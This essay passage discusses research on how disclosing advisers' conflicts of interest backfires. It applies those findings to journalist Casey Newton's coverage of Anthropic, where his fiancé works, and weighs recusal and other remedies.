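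Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, while others earned more when it was high and so had a reason to exaggerate. Cain and his colleagues told only some of the guessers about the second arrangement.

| How the adviser earned money | Did the guesser know? | Average suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | Yes | About $16 |
| High guesses | No | About $20 |
| High guesses | Yes | About $24 |

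Disclosing the conflict led advisers to exaggerate by roughly another $4, perhaps because they expected the guessers to discount their advice or felt that a warning made exaggeration fair. The guessers did discount the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Their guesses were worse than those of people who had received no warning, and the advisers earned more.

In later experiments, Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain also found that people who heard about an adviser's conflict of interest trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing would look like an accusation. They felt less pressure when they could decide in private.

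The second problem hardly applies to Newton, because newsletter readers already decide in private. The first is also less serious for him than for the advisers in the experiment, who were dealing with strangers and had a direct payment to gain. Newton writes for the same subscribers every week and would lose some of them if they caught him favouring Anthropic.

A guesser in the experiment at least had a number to adjust, but someone who reads that Newton's fiancé works at Anthropic can't tell how much to discount the column, if at all. Readers who see the same disclosure above every AI column may also stop noticing it.

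Disclosure seems to work better when people can avoid the conflict. Sah and Loewenstein found in *Nothing to Declare* (2014) that advisers who could turn down a conflict of interest were more likely to do so if they would otherwise have to disclose it. A reporter might likewise sell shares or refuse a speaking fee to avoid having to disclose them, but Newton couldn't reasonably be expected to end his engagement.

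### What else Newton could do

Separate finances reduce the money at stake and have no downside for readers. But they can't remove Newton's personal interest, since he would presumably care if Anthropic laid off his fiancé or if a scandal made the job miserable.

Recusal would deal with that more directly, because nobody could suspect Newton of going easy on Anthropic if he stopped writing about it. But readers would lose an experienced reporter's work on one of the most important labs, and he could still help Anthropic by criticising OpenAI. He would have to stop covering AI to remove the conflict entirely, and AI is now Platformer's main subject and the whole purpose of his podcast, Machine Gods.

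A large newsroom can reassign a reporter instead of relying on disclosure. Under The New York Times's ethics handbook, disclosure is enough in some cases, but a reporter with a serious tie may withdraw from certain stories or change beats. The Information has assigned several reporters to OpenAI and Anthropic, so one could take over from another, and subscribers would lose little except the first reporter's contacts. At Platformer, a junior colleague who took over coverage of Anthropic would still work for Newton.

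A partial recusal would probably give readers the best balance. Newton could keep writing columns about public events at Anthropic, where readers can compare his judgement with other people's. An outside editor could decide what to do with exclusive tips about the company, since readers wouldn't know if Newton dropped one. On Machine Gods, Kevin Roose could interview Anthropic's executives without Newton. Platformer would have to pay the editor, and listeners would lose Newton's questions in a few interviews.
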